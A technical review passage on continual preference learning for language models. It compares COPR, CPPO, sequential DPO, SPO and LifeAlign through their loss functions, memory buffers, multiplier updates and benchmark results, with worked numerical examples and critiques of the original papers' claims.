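DPO's loss has no such stopping point. With the same β and the previous policy as its reference model, it still pushes on this pair with 68% of its initial strength when the share reaches 0.72, and with 15% when the share reaches 0.99. If many people had compared these two answers and some had disagreed, DPO would also stop at a finite gap. But most prompts have only one comparison, and a method that replays old data trains on the same few pairs repeatedly. A fixed target is most useful in this case, because repeated training moves the policy toward the target but not past it.

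COPR's target multiplies the previous policy's odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on their rewards and β. In this example the factor is 3.8, which moves the odds of the preferred answer from 2:3 to about 5:2. Whole answers often differ in probability by much more than 2:3. Of the two 50-token summaries compared earlier, one was about 9,000 times as likely as the other. If people prefer the less likely summary, the same factor still leaves the other one about 2,400 times as likely. Classic RLHF has the same optimum for the same reward, so this limit comes from the KL penalty and is not specific to COPR.

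### Does matching the shares match the policy?

With enough answers, matching the target shares makes the policy match the ideal policy. Suppose the policy's shares equal the target shares in every possible set of answers. In a set containing A and B, the policy's probability for each answer is then the same multiple, γ, of the ideal probability. Any other answer C also appears in some set with A, so γ is the same for every answer. Since both distributions sum to one, γ must be 1, and the policy is the ideal policy.

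A preference dataset typically has two answers per prompt, which leaves γ unconstrained. In the example, the loss is essentially zero whether the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.036 and 0.014 or 0.00036 and 0.00014. In the second case, the policy gives nearly all the probability to unranked answers, and the loss does not restrict which ones.

The paper derives a minimum for the resulting damage. If $p$ is the total probability that the ideal policy gives to the ranked answers, then

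$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) \ge \gamma p \log \gamma + (1 - \gamma p) \log \frac{1 - \gamma p}{1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.95$, halving the probabilities ($\gamma = 0.5$) produces a divergence of at least 0.91. The paper uses this value of $p$ to illustrate the danger, but two particular answers of ordinary length make up a tiny fraction of what a language model might write. At $p = 0.05$ the minimum is only 0.008, and for realistic answers it is practically zero, so the bound doesn't show that the problem is serious in practice. The paper's training curves are better evidence, because a run with sharply reduced probabilities for the ranked answers learned the preferences less well than a normal run.

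COPR's remedy is a supervised term, which adds the negative log-probability of the top-ranked answer to the loss for the current task:

$$J_t(\theta) = J^{\mathrm{fit}}_t(\theta) + J^{\mathrm{sft}}_t(\theta).$$

This raises the absolute probability of the best answer, and it tends to raise the others too, because the fitting loss keeps the answers in proportion. The two terms conflict slightly, since the supervised term always pushes the best answer's share higher. If that term is summed over the answer's tokens, the combined loss for the example pair is lowest at a share of about 0.78 instead of 0.72.

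### Storing the old targets

After each task, COPR stores a random sample of that task's prompts and ranked answers in a memory buffer, along with the answers' target shares. For the pair above, it would store 0.72 and 0.28. The constraint requires nothing else from the old policies, so the developer doesn't need to keep them or run them again. In the main experiments, the 5% sample is about 1,760 examples from the question-answering task and 740 from the summarization task.

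The stored numbers are the policy's targets, which it may not have reached. Distillation methods such as Learning without Forgetting instead train a model to reproduce its earlier behaviour, including its mistakes. In COPR, a policy that reached a share of only 0.65 on the pair during task 1 still has 0.72 as its target during task 2, so it can keep improving on old preferences while it learns new ones.

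Each old task $i$ has one constraint, which applies the fitting loss to that task's part of the buffer, $R_i$:

$$C_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R_i}\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}_x|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} \big[\log P_\theta(y \mid \mathcal{Y}_x) - \log P^*_i(y \mid \mathcal{Y}_x)\big]^2 - d_i \le 0.$$

The threshold $d_i$ is the error that the policy's "initial parameters" produce on the same examples. These are most likely the parameters at the start of the current task. If so, each constraint requires the policy to fit the old targets at least as well as it did before training on the current task began.

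Under that reading, the threshold can loosen over a long sequence of tasks. If the error on task 1 rises from 0.03 to 0.10 during task 2, the threshold for task 1 is 0.10 when task 3 begins. A developer could prevent this by keeping the lowest threshold each task has had.

The constraints also leave out the supervised term, which addresses absolute probabilities for the current task. They restrict only the relative probabilities of the stored answers, so the policy can satisfy all of them while becoming far less likely to write any of those answers. Skills shared across tasks may keep the old answers likely anyway.

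### Multipliers that respond to forgetting

Gradient descent can't enforce a constraint directly, so COPR uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool from constrained optimisation. Each old task gets a positive multiplier $\lambda_i$, and training solves

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[J_t(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lambda_i\, C_i(\theta)\Big].$$

The policy's parameters move to lower this total and the multipliers move to raise it. A multiplier can raise the total only by growing while its constraint is violated, or by shrinking while its constraint is satisfied. The updates at step $m$ are

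$$\ln \lambda_i^{m+1} = \ln \lambda_i^m + \alpha\, \lambda_i^m\, C_i(\theta^m),$$

$$\theta^{m+1} = \theta^m - \frac{\eta}{\Lambda}\, \nabla_\theta \Big[J_t(\theta^m) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lambda_i\, C_i(\theta^m)\Big], \qquad \Lambda = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lambda_i.$$

Here α and η are the learning rates for the multipliers and the policy. (This α is unrelated to CPPO's α.) Updating the logarithm keeps each multiplier above zero, and dividing by $\Lambda$ stops large multipliers from making the steps too big.

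Suppose the memory for task 1 holds only the example pair. When task 2 begins, the policy gives the preferred answer a share of 0.65, and the resulting error of 0.03 becomes the threshold. Later in task 2, the share has fallen to 0.50 and the error is 0.23, which violates the constraint by 0.20. The logarithm of the multiplier then rises by α times the multiplier times 0.20. The policy takes a step on the combined loss, which pulls it toward the new task's targets and pulls the old pair's share back toward 0.72. If the share rises above 0.65, the multiplier begins to shrink but never reaches zero, so the old pair continues to have a weaker effect on the updates.

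In the February 2024 version of *COPR*, α is 0.001, so a multiplier of 1 would grow to 1.0002 in this update. The last task in the main benchmark takes about 430 updates at that version's batch size of 64. If the violation stayed at 0.20 throughout, the multiplier would end at 1.09. If the share fell to 0.13, for a violation of 2, the multiplier would reach nearly 7 over the same number of updates, because a larger multiplier also grows faster. At this setting, the multiplier rises substantially only when forgetting is severe and persists.

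Multipliers also rise more easily than they fall. The error can't go below zero, so it can fall below the constraint's threshold by at most the threshold itself (0.03 in the example), but it can exceed the threshold by any amount. A large multiplier will therefore take a long time to come down even when the policy has learned the old task well, which may slow learning on the current task unnecessarily.

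The multipliers also depend on noisy measurements. The February version's algorithm goes through the new data and the memory together, so in the last task an average batch of 64 would contain about four examples from the first task and fewer than two from the second. The low value of α helps here because it keeps a few unusual examples from changing the weights much.

Unless the multipliers fall, dividing by $\Lambda$ gives each new task less weight than the previous task had when it was new. With every multiplier at 1, the new task has half the total weight in task 2, a third in task 3 and a tenth in task 10.

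### Whole tasks or single answers

CPPO and COPR both adjust the balance between learning new preferences and keeping old ones during training. CPPO weights each answer by its reward and probability, and needs no old data. COPR has one weight per old task and sets it by measuring how well the policy still fits a sample of that task. CPPO doesn't measure forgetting, so its weights would be the same whether or not the policy had lost its earlier preferences, as long as the new answers had the same rewards and probabilities.

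Besides having to store data, COPR has the drawback of applying the same multiplier to every remembered example from a task. If people have changed their minds about a tenth of those examples, COPR preserves the outdated preferences as strongly as the rest. CPPO can let one old behavior change while preserving others, but only as well as its reward model can distinguish between them.

COPR applies its constraints to old prompts, whereas CPPO's penalty covers only new ones. Luo and colleagues' bound suggests that drift should be controlled on old prompts. However, the bound doesn't cover COPR, because it concerns the policy's whole distribution over answers, and COPR checks only the relative probabilities of a few stored answers.

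COPR is also simpler to run than standard PPO because it needs only two models, the policy and its frozen predecessor, instead of four. But it trains on a fixed set of answers, so it loses the protection that training on the model's own answers seems to provide and relies on its constraints to compensate.

### From COPF to COPR

COPR developed in stages. *COPF* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the target shares and the idea of storing them, and the February 2024 preprint added the multipliers.

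| | COPF, October 2023 | COPR, February 2024 | COPR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Fixed and linear in rank, or drawn from a normal distribution | Fixed and linear in rank | Linear in rank, with a range drawn from a Beta distribution |
| Fitting loss | KL divergence | KL divergence | Squared log difference |
| Weight on old tasks | Fixed | Multipliers | Multipliers |
| Supervised term | No | Yes | Yes |
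| Old data kept | 1% | 5% | 5% |

COPF weighted examples from memory the same as new ones. With 1% of the old data in memory, old tasks had very little influence on the total loss, and nothing increased that influence when the policy began to forget.

The published version's reward sets milder targets on average than the fixed linear reward. The linear reward gives two answers −1/2 and 1/2, which would set the target share in the worked example at 0.83. In the published version, the average draw sets it at 0.72, but individual draws can set it anywhere from 0.40, which means no change, to 0.97.

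Zhang and colleagues also gave COPF a way to learn from unranked answers. They added an output to the policy and trained it to score answers, as a reward model does, while the policy learned from human rankings. The model could then rank new answers itself and train on those rankings. The published method leaves this out and learns only from rankings it is given.

DPO's updates on a pair of answers shrink as the gap between the answers widens, but Zhang and colleagues argued in the 2023 version of the COPR paper that they grow. The 2025 version argues more soundly that DPO's loss is lowest when the gap is infinite, but it wrongly adds that the preferred answer's probability must approach 1. Only the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's has to keep growing, and that can happen while both answers become less likely.

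## What did the COPR experiments show?

After training on three different tasks in sequence, COPR had better average scores than DPO or CPPO and came close to retraining on all the data. Most of its lead over DPO came from learning each task better, and only a little from forgetting less. When the subject changed but the task stayed the same, CPPO scored higher than COPR. The differences between CPPO and COPR are small in both tests compared with the variation between runs, so the reversal may be due to chance.

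### Three tasks with Llama-7B

The main experiment in *COPR* takes Llama-7B through three tasks, each with its own judge model:

- Answering questions from HH-RLHF, with 35,200 training examples. The judge is SteamSHP, the preference model that also graded CPPO's domain test.
- Summarizing Reddit posts from TL;DR, with 14,800 examples. The judge is a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model based on GPT-J.
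- Continuing film reviews from the IMDB website on a positive note, with 24,900 examples. The judge is DistilBERT, a small classifier that checks only whether the text sounds positive.

Each judge scores answers to 1,000 test prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. Average accuracy (AA) counts a gain of 0.01 equally on all three scales, although that gain may not represent the same improvement on each.

COPR keeps 5% of the old data, and the DPO and RRHF baselines replay the same share. CPPO keeps none, and iterated RLHF keeps all of it. RRHF is a ranking method that raises the preferred answer's probability only until it exceeds the rejected one's.

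| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | AA | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in sequence | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.720 | −0.043 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.725 | −0.011 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
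| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Iterated RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

(The paper gives no AA for iterated RLHF, so 0.786 is the mean of its three scores. In the first row, the three scores average 0.708, not the printed 0.720.)

COPR's lead over DPO is probably real. The robustness tests in the February 2024 preprint of *COPR* used three random seeds. If the main results did too, the 95% confidence interval for the lead over DPO is about 0.002 to 0.038. The lead over CPPO is larger but less certain, because CPPO's scores varied much more between runs. On the same assumption, its interval is −0.02 to +0.10.

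The paper calls COPR's performance comparable to that of iterated RLHF. The averages differ by only 0.008, but iterated RLHF's score on each task varied by 0.04 to 0.07 between runs, so the true gap could be much larger or favour COPR.

The paper also states that all the preference methods beat the supervised ones, but its results contradict this. DER++, a supervised method that replays old examples along with the model's old outputs, reached 0.743, slightly above CPPO and well above RRHF.

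### Better learning or less forgetting?

RRHF and supervised training with EWC both forgot less than COPR, as measured by backward transfer, but their scores were lower to begin with. Adding each method's average drop in score back to its final scores shows how well it did on the first two tasks just after learning them. RRHF averaged 0.78 and COPR 0.85. By the end of the sequence, COPR had dropped to 0.83, which was still above RRHF's initial average.

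*COPR* attributes RRHF's good retention to its loss, which is zero once the policy ranks a pair correctly, so replaying that pair can't cause overfitting. The paper attributes RRHF's low scores to its lack of a reference model and its inability to learn that one preference is stronger than another.

Forgetting also explains little of COPR's advantage over DPO. If DPO had forgotten only as much as COPR did, its AA would have been about 0.762 instead of 0.758, which would close a sixth of the gap.

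COPR's average loss of 0.019 also seems to combine a larger loss on one old task with a gain on the other. Its average incremental accuracy of 0.847, together with AA and BWT, implies that its question-answering score averaged about 0.92 over the tests after tasks 1 and 2, compared with a final score of 0.866. The forgetting measure shows that the score after task 1 was at least as high as the score after task 2, so COPR lost roughly 0.05 or more on question answering. Its summarization score must then have risen slightly during the film-review task. The same calculation gives DPO a loss of roughly 0.04 or more on question answering, so it isn't clear which method forgot the first task more.

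In the February version of *COPR*, the method forgot more than DPO (a BWT of −0.029 against −0.024) but still had the higher AA (0.774). The DPO results are identical in the two versions, so the team improved its own method between versions and compared it with the same baseline runs. In the 2023 version, COPR with a linear reward also scored 0.015 higher than DPO when both used only 1% of the old data, so COPR has stayed ahead of DPO through several changes to the method.

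### Which parts of COPR matter

The ablations remove or replace one part of the method at a time:

| Version | AA | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Full COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| No supervised term | 0.772 | −0.017 |
| Multipliers fixed at 1 | 0.759 | −0.028 |
| Plain replay instead of constraints | 0.752 | −0.025 |
| No fitting loss on the new task | 0.733 | −0.044 |
| No constraints | 0.712 | −0.056 |

Using old data in some form has the largest effect. Plain replay recovers 0.040 of the 0.066 that COPR loses without its constraints, and the constraints add the remaining 0.026. Removing the supervised term slightly reduces forgetting, which the paper attributes to the policy learning each new task less well and so having less to forget.

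With its multipliers fixed at 1, COPR scores about the same as DPO with replay, so its lead seems to depend on letting the multipliers vary. *COPR* concludes that adjusting the strength of the constraints during training works better than keeping it fixed.

The February version of *COPR* casts doubt on that conclusion, because it also tested how fast the multipliers should change:

| Learning rate of the multipliers | AA | BWT |
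|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.772 | −0.029 |
| 0.001 (default) | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.763 | −0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.741 | −0.028 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.761 | −0.031 |

As calculated in the previous section, the multipliers barely move at the default rate unless forgetting is severe. At a tenth of that rate they should be almost constant, yet AA stayed at 0.772, above the 0.761 of the version with multipliers fixed at 1. Perhaps the multipliers started at some other value, in which case a well-chosen constant might work equally well. Chance could also explain a difference of this size. Updating the multipliers faster lowered AA without reducing forgetting, as one would expect if they rise more easily than they fall and then slow learning on the new task.

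COPR was fairly robust to other changes in that version. Across four task orders, AA ranged from 0.762 to 0.784, though BWT varied from −0.006 to −0.049. Replacing Llama-7B with each of three other models of similar size gave an AA of 0.751 to 0.796. AA was 0.764 with 1% of the old data stored and 0.784 with 10%. Storing 2% worked slightly better than storing 5%, so differences of about 0.004 are probably noise. The preprint reports these tests only for COPR, so they don't show whether its lead over DPO would hold under the same changes.

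### Diversity and ratings

COPR's clearest advantage over DPO is that its text is more varied. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences in the output that are different from one another, was 0.69 for human-written answers, 0.66 for COPR, 0.50 for RRHF and 0.42 for DPO. COPR also ranked ahead of RRHF, and RRHF ahead of DPO, on three other measures, which covered vocabulary, entropy and overlap between answers. On two of those three, COPR's answers were slightly more varied than the human ones.

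This fits the argument that DPO trains too hard on replayed pairs. In the paper's experiments, DPO also kept widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers for pairs in memory as new tasks arrived. But COPR differs from DPO in other ways, including its supervised term, and the paper doesn't report diversity for COPR without that term. It also doesn't report diversity for DPO trained on a single task, which would show how much of the loss of diversity comes from training on tasks in sequence.

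*COPR* presents the diversity results as evidence against preference collapse, in which a model disregards the preferences of a minority. This evidence is only indirect, because a model can vary its wording a great deal while always producing answers that the majority prefers, and none of the tests separates majority from minority preferences.

GPT-4 also rated answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, helpfulness, correctness, coherence and safety. It was shown each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first one. COPR did better than DPO and RRHF, and DPO was notably weak on coherence, which in this rating included repetition. In one example, when asked whether to do anything about slugs in the garden, DPO answered only "They sure are pretty", while COPR suggested mulch and a beer trap.

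The human ratings agree with GPT-4's, but they are not an independent check, because the human assessors modified GPT-4's results. The paper shows both sets of ratings only as charts, without sample sizes or error bars. GPT-4 also missed at least one plain mistake. It gave 4.75 to a COPR ending for a review of John Huston's *The Dead*, although the ending calls *The Dead* the director's next film.

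Part of this evaluation may also have used an older version of COPR. The 2025 paper uses a different reward and fitting loss from the February 2024 preprint, but its sample answers are word for word the same.

### New subjects instead of new tasks

The domain test uses the Stanford Human Preferences data in the same three groups of Reddit forums as the CPPO experiments. Here CPPO has the highest average accuracy:

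| Method | AA | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in sequence | 0.832 ± 0.006 | −0.022 |
| DPO with replay | 0.858 ± 0.022 | −0.021 |
| COPR | 0.877 ± 0.010 | −0.001 |
| Iterated RLHF | 0.879 ± 0.049 | −0.000 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 0.890 ± 0.042 | −0.013 |

COPR forgot almost nothing, so CPPO's lead must again come from learning the tasks better. That lead is only 0.013, well within the uncertainty of about 0.1 in either direction from three runs of each method. COPR's scores varied much less between runs, which would matter to a developer who can train only once.

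The figures for CPPO and iterated RLHF match those in the CPPO paper, so the team probably compared COPR with its earlier runs instead of training the two methods again. In the 2023 version of *COPR*, an early variant scored 0.897 on this test, above CPPO's 0.890. SteamSHP also graded the test in that version, and the baselines' scores on HH-RLHF hardly changed between versions, so it is reasonable to compare scores across the two. The ranking may therefore depend on the variant of COPR.

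### Does the reward model explain the reversal?

*COPR* attributes CPPO's change of rank to its reward model, which learns each new dataset while MAS limits forgetting. According to the paper, MAS works well when the subject changes but becomes a bottleneck when the task changes. This is plausible, because what a reward model has learned usually transfers better to a new subject than to a new task.

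The comparison between CPPO and iterated RLHF gives this explanation some support. Both methods use PPO or a variant of it, but iterated RLHF trains its reward model on all the data. It beat CPPO by 0.044 on the three tasks and trailed it by 0.011 on the three groups of forums. However, iterated RLHF also trains the policy on the old prompts, which could produce the same pattern, and its scores are very noisy.

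The paper doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on the three-task sequence, which would be the direct test. For CPPO, Zhang and colleagues had measured this accuracy only on two sets of Reddit summaries, where MAS halved the forgetting. The nearest evidence on different tasks comes from the February version of *COPR*, which applied MAS to a policy trained with supervised learning. On the same three tasks, MAS improved BWT from −0.043 to −0.014, almost exactly as much as EWC did. A reward model might behave differently, but this result gives no sign that MAS fails when the task changes.

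The timing of CPPO's losses also weakens the explanation. If CPPO had forgotten as little as COPR on the three tasks, the gap between them would have shrunk only from 0.036 to 0.028. Forgetting in the reward model can't easily explain the remaining gap, because CPPO trains the policy only on the current task's prompts, just after the reward model has learned that task's comparisons. MAS could still hurt CPPO by slowing the reward model's learning of new comparisons. But the published averages imply that CPPO's question-answering score averaged about 0.81 over the tests after tasks 1 and 2, compared with 0.92 for COPR. CPPO was therefore probably already behind after the first task, when there was no earlier task for MAS to protect.

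Running CPPO on the three tasks with a reward model trained on all the comparisons would show how much MAS reduces CPPO's performance. Six of the seven CPPO authors also worked on the 2025 COPR paper, so they presumably knew how to run CPPO well. The overlap also means that largely the same group produced both the evidence for the reversal and the explanation of it.

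## How has DPO been adapted to sequences of preference datasets?

The simplest way to use DPO on a sequence of datasets is to run it on each in turn, starting each run from the previous run's model. Developers already do this. *Thomson* (2026) describes one team's training pipeline, which ran DPO on a broad mix of preferences and then on synthetic research tasks. The team used DPO to prepare the model for reinforcement learning because supervised fine-tuning had quickly damaged its general abilities, even with generic data mixed in.

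A model trained with plain DPO on one dataset after another can still lose much of what it learned from an earlier dataset, as the HH-RLHF results showed. Several methods try to prevent this by changing DPO's loss or by controlling how the updates from different tasks combine.

### The choice of reference model

A developer who starts on a second dataset has to choose a reference model for it. One option is to keep the original model, $\pi_0$. The ideal policy for the second task is then

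$$\pi_2^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

which contains no trace of the first task's reward. Whatever the policy keeps from task 1 survives only because training started from $\pi_1$ and stopped before it reached this optimum.

The other option is to use $\pi_1$, the policy trained on the first task, as the reference model. If every stage reaches its optimum, as in the idealised case described earlier, the final policy is the original one reweighted by the exponential of the summed rewards. In theory, sequential DPO therefore needs no old data or extra term to remember earlier tasks, as long as each stage uses the previous stage's policy as its reference.

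Suppose the original model is equally likely to give answers A and B, task 1's reward is 2 higher for A, task 2's is 1 higher for B, and $\beta = 1$. After task 1, the policy gives A with probability 0.88. If the reference then moves to this policy, task 2 lowers the probability to 0.73, because A's total reward across both tasks is still 1 higher than B's. If the reference stays at the original model, the ideal probability of A after task 2 is 0.27, the same as if task 1 had never happened.

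Moving the reference also removes any limit on the model's total distance from the original. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains on pairs of increasing difficulty and moves the reference after each stage, notes that each move resets the KL penalty to zero. Summing ten rewards with a given β has the same effect as training once on their average with a tenth of that β, so after ten tasks the penalty for moving away from the original model is only a tenth as strong. The sum also gives abandoned preferences as much weight as current ones, which some methods try to correct by discounting old comparisons by age.

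Researchers have mostly justified moving references as a way to keep training stable rather than to preserve memory. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that a fixed reference goes stale and makes the gradients noisy, but that updating it too often may hinder convergence. Its method updates the reference only when the policy's KL divergence from it passes a threshold. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one direct comparison in which a moving reference outperformed a fixed one. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a stronger reference model helped only when it was compatible with the model being trained. The previous policy is automatically compatible because training starts from it.

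### Why the rewards don't add up in practice

The rewards add up exactly only if each stage learns the correct reward for every prompt. If a dataset contains no information about a prompt, that stage's reward should be constant for the prompt, and the policy's answers should not change. But DPO fits the reward only on the pairs in the current dataset. On all other prompts, the implied reward is whatever the parameter changes happen to produce.

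Standard DPO doesn't correct this. *BAPO* (2024), a paper on adapting models to individual users, points out that the KL constraint in DPO depends only on the tokens of the ranked answers. It doesn't restrict what the model does on task 1's prompts while it learns task 2.

It's possible to measure the unintended reward, because margins add up across stages just as rewards do. Let $m_t$ be the margin that stage $t$ adds to a pair:

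$$m_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In tests by Bhandari and colleagues, the average margin on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs, measured against the original model, was 0.731 after helpfulness training and then 0.228 after harmlessness training. The harmlessness stage therefore lowered the average by 0.503, even though the two sets of prompts hardly overlap.

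The balance between tasks also depends on how long the model trains on each one, because DPO's loss on a pair with only one comparison keeps falling as the margin grows. A dataset that gets more passes or a higher learning rate will usually contribute larger margins to the sum, whether or not people care more about it.

### Adding the old reward again

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add an explicit constraint for earlier preferences. Their method (SPO) maximises the new reward while limiting the KL divergence from the previous policy and requiring every earlier reward to stay above a threshold. For two tasks, the ideal policy is

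$$\pi_2^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where α sets the importance of the old reward. (CPPO and COPR use the same letter for other things.) The same rearrangement that produces DPO turns this into a loss on the new pairs:

$$L_{\mathrm{SPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_2 - \alpha\, m_1)\big].$$

Here $m_1$ measures how far the first stage shifted the model toward the answer that people prefer in the second. SPO trains harder on a pair than DPO would when both tasks favour the same answer ($m_1$ is positive), and less hard when they disagree ($m_1$ is negative). With α = 0.1, the paper's main setting, SPO initially trains on a pair at 0.45 of the maximum strength when $m_1 = -2$ and 0.55 when $m_1 = 2$, compared with 0.50 for DPO.

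With α = 0, SPO is plain sequential DPO, whose ideal policy already includes the first reward. Substituting the ideal $\pi_1$ into SPO's formula therefore gives that reward a total weight of $1 + \alpha$. SPO overweights the first reward rather than restoring a missing term, presumably by enough to offset some of the loss that occurs in real training.

This overweighting grows with the number of tasks. For stage $n$, SPO's loss uses

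$$m_n - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \alpha (1-\alpha)^{i-1}\, m_{n-i},$$

so the margins from older stages appear to count for less and less. But each of those margins already includes extra copies of the rewards before it. Working backwards through the stages shows that the reward from task $k$ ends with a total weight of $1 + \alpha(n-k)$. *STAGE* (2026), a paper on aligning models with many preferences at once, adapts SPO as a baseline with 15 stages. At α = 0.1, a sequence of that length would give the first reward 2.4 times the weight of the last.

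#### What SPO has to store

Lou and colleagues describe SPO as very efficient because it can save the earlier policies' probabilities and reuse them. This works in their experiments because people ranked the same pairs of answers on several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. When each task brings new pairs, the developer has to run every earlier policy on them, and so must keep them all, or at least their adapters. SPO's constraint also applies only to the new pairs, much as CPPO's penalty applies only to new prompts. Because the experiments reuse the same pairs, they can't show whether the constraint preserves behaviour on old pairs when new ones arrive.

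In the main test, Lou and colleagues trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. They modified the data so that refusals counted as harmless answers, which made the two goals conflict. GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter SPO model's answers to those of plain sequential DPO on 78% to 82% of helpfulness questions but only 41% to 42% of harmlessness questions, so SPO kept more of the earlier helpfulness training but learned less harmlessness. When harmlessness training continued for five passes over the data, the plain DPO model refused 46% of 200 safe questions, while the SPO model refused none.

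An artificial test with four tasks gave a clearer result. Each task rewarded answers that contained its own marker, and the other three markers appeared at random in 10% of answers. After training on all four tasks, the plain DPO model used the markers, in training order, in 11%, 1%, 0% and almost 100% of its answers. SPO used them in 98%, 78%, 65% and 83%. Of the first three markers, SPO used the oldest most often, as we would expect from the growing weights.

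The plain DPO result is surprising because all four tasks could use the same prompts, and the final task's data were neutral about the older markers. A likely explanation is that the data covered too few of the answers the policy would have given. If the markers appeared independently, only about one answer in 1,000 contained all three older ones, so the last stage had almost no examples of the behaviour it was supposed to preserve.

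### Training less on pairs the model has learned

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combine a modified DPO loss with stored examples and a filter on parameter updates. Their loss multiplies DPO's by a factor that shrinks as the policy learns a pair:

$$L = -\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big)^2 \log \sigma(r),$$

where $r$ is the pair's margin against the reference model. This is a form of focal loss, which concentrates training on examples that the model still gets wrong.

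The effect on training depends on the gradient. Writing $p = \sigma(r)$, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to $r$ is $-(1-p)$. The derivative of LifeAlign's loss is

$$-(1-p)^2\big[(1-p) - 2p \ln p\big],$$

so the ratio of LifeAlign's gradient to DPO's is $(1-p)\big[(1-p) - 2p \ln p\big]$.

| Margin $r$ | Factor $(1-\sigma(r))^2$ | Gradient relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
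| −2 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

At $r = 0$, the factor is only 0.25, and it doesn't reach 0.9 until $r$ falls to about −2.9. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that it "remains close to 1" when $r$ is zero or negative, which would make the loss nearly identical to DPO's. The gradient shrinks less than the factor does, because raising $r$ also lowers the factor, which reduces the loss further. Still, if the reference model is the one from which training starts, every new pair begins at $r = 0$, where LifeAlign's gradient is 60% of DPO's.

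For pairs with large margins, LifeAlign's loss works as Li and colleagues intend. At $r = 2$ its gradient is almost zero, whereas DPO's is still 12% of its maximum. This addresses the problem of training repeatedly on the same stored pairs, which COPR solves with a fixed target. COPR also pushes the policy back if it goes past the target, while LifeAlign only stops pushing it forward. If later training lowers a stored pair's margin, LifeAlign's gradient on that pair grows again.

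LifeAlign can treat old pairs as learned only if its reference model hasn't learned them too. If the reference moved to the previous policy before each task, the margins on all stored pairs would return to zero, and LifeAlign would train on them as if they were new. The paper describes its reference as the "unadapted" model, which probably means the model before any of this training. Using a fixed reference gives up the theoretical advantage of a moving one, so old preferences have to come from the stored pairs.

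A focal loss also increases the influence of mislabelled pairs. If the labeller picked the wrong answer and the model learns the right one from the rest of the data, the margin on that pair stays negative. The pair keeps its full gradient while the gradients on correctly labelled pairs shrink.

#### The replay buffer

LifeAlign keeps pairs from earlier datasets in a fixed-size buffer and trains on each new dataset shuffled together with the buffer. It then adds a random 20% of the new dataset to the buffer, removing the oldest pairs if there isn't enough room. COPR keeps only 5%, but it keeps a sample from every task. If the sequence is long enough, LifeAlign will remove all the pairs from the first tasks, and its loss will no longer directly protect against forgetting those tasks.

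#### Filtering the adapter update

After training on a task, LifeAlign edits the change to the LoRA adapter before adding it to the model. It first removes presumed noise, using singular value decomposition to split the matrix of changes into simple components of different strengths. It keeps the strongest components until they account for 90% of the sum of squared strengths. For example, if the strengths were 4, 2 and 1, their squares would be 16, 4 and 1. The first component would account for 76% of the total and the first two for 95%, so LifeAlign would drop the third.

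It then compares the remaining update with the updates from earlier tasks. It treats each one as a long list of numbers, or vector, and splits the new vector into a part that lies along the earlier ones, $u_{\mathrm{overlap}}$, and a part at right angles to them all, $u_{\mathrm{new}}$. The model receives

$$u = u_{\mathrm{new}} + \lambda\, u_{\mathrm{overlap}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

For example, if an update has length 1 and its cosine similarity with the only earlier update is 0.6, the part along the earlier update has length 0.6, and LifeAlign cuts it to 0.3. The perpendicular part keeps its length of 0.8.

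LifeAlign halves the part of a new update that overlaps with an earlier one, whether the two point in the same or opposite directions. Li and colleagues call this overlap a conflict, but it can also occur when task 2 moves the adapter further in the direction that helped task 1. Checking the sign of the overlap would distinguish the two cases, at least when there is only one earlier update.

It is also unclear how much the updates usually overlap. After five tasks, the earlier updates span at most five directions in a space with very many dimensions. The gradients that Bhandari and colleagues measured for successive objectives were almost at right angles, and if LifeAlign's updates are too, halving the overlap changes very little. They note that such measurements also depend on how LoRA scales its two matrices, since different pairs of matrices can produce the same change to the model.

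The LifeAlign paper reports that performance peaks at λ = 0.5, which suggests that the overlap matters. It explains the peak by saying that high values of λ constrain new learning too much, but this doesn't fit the formula, in which λ = 1 leaves the update unchanged and λ = 0 removes the overlap completely. In the ablations, the two filters together reduced forgetting more than the focal loss did. The paper doesn't test the filters separately, so the noise filter may be responsible for much of that reduction.

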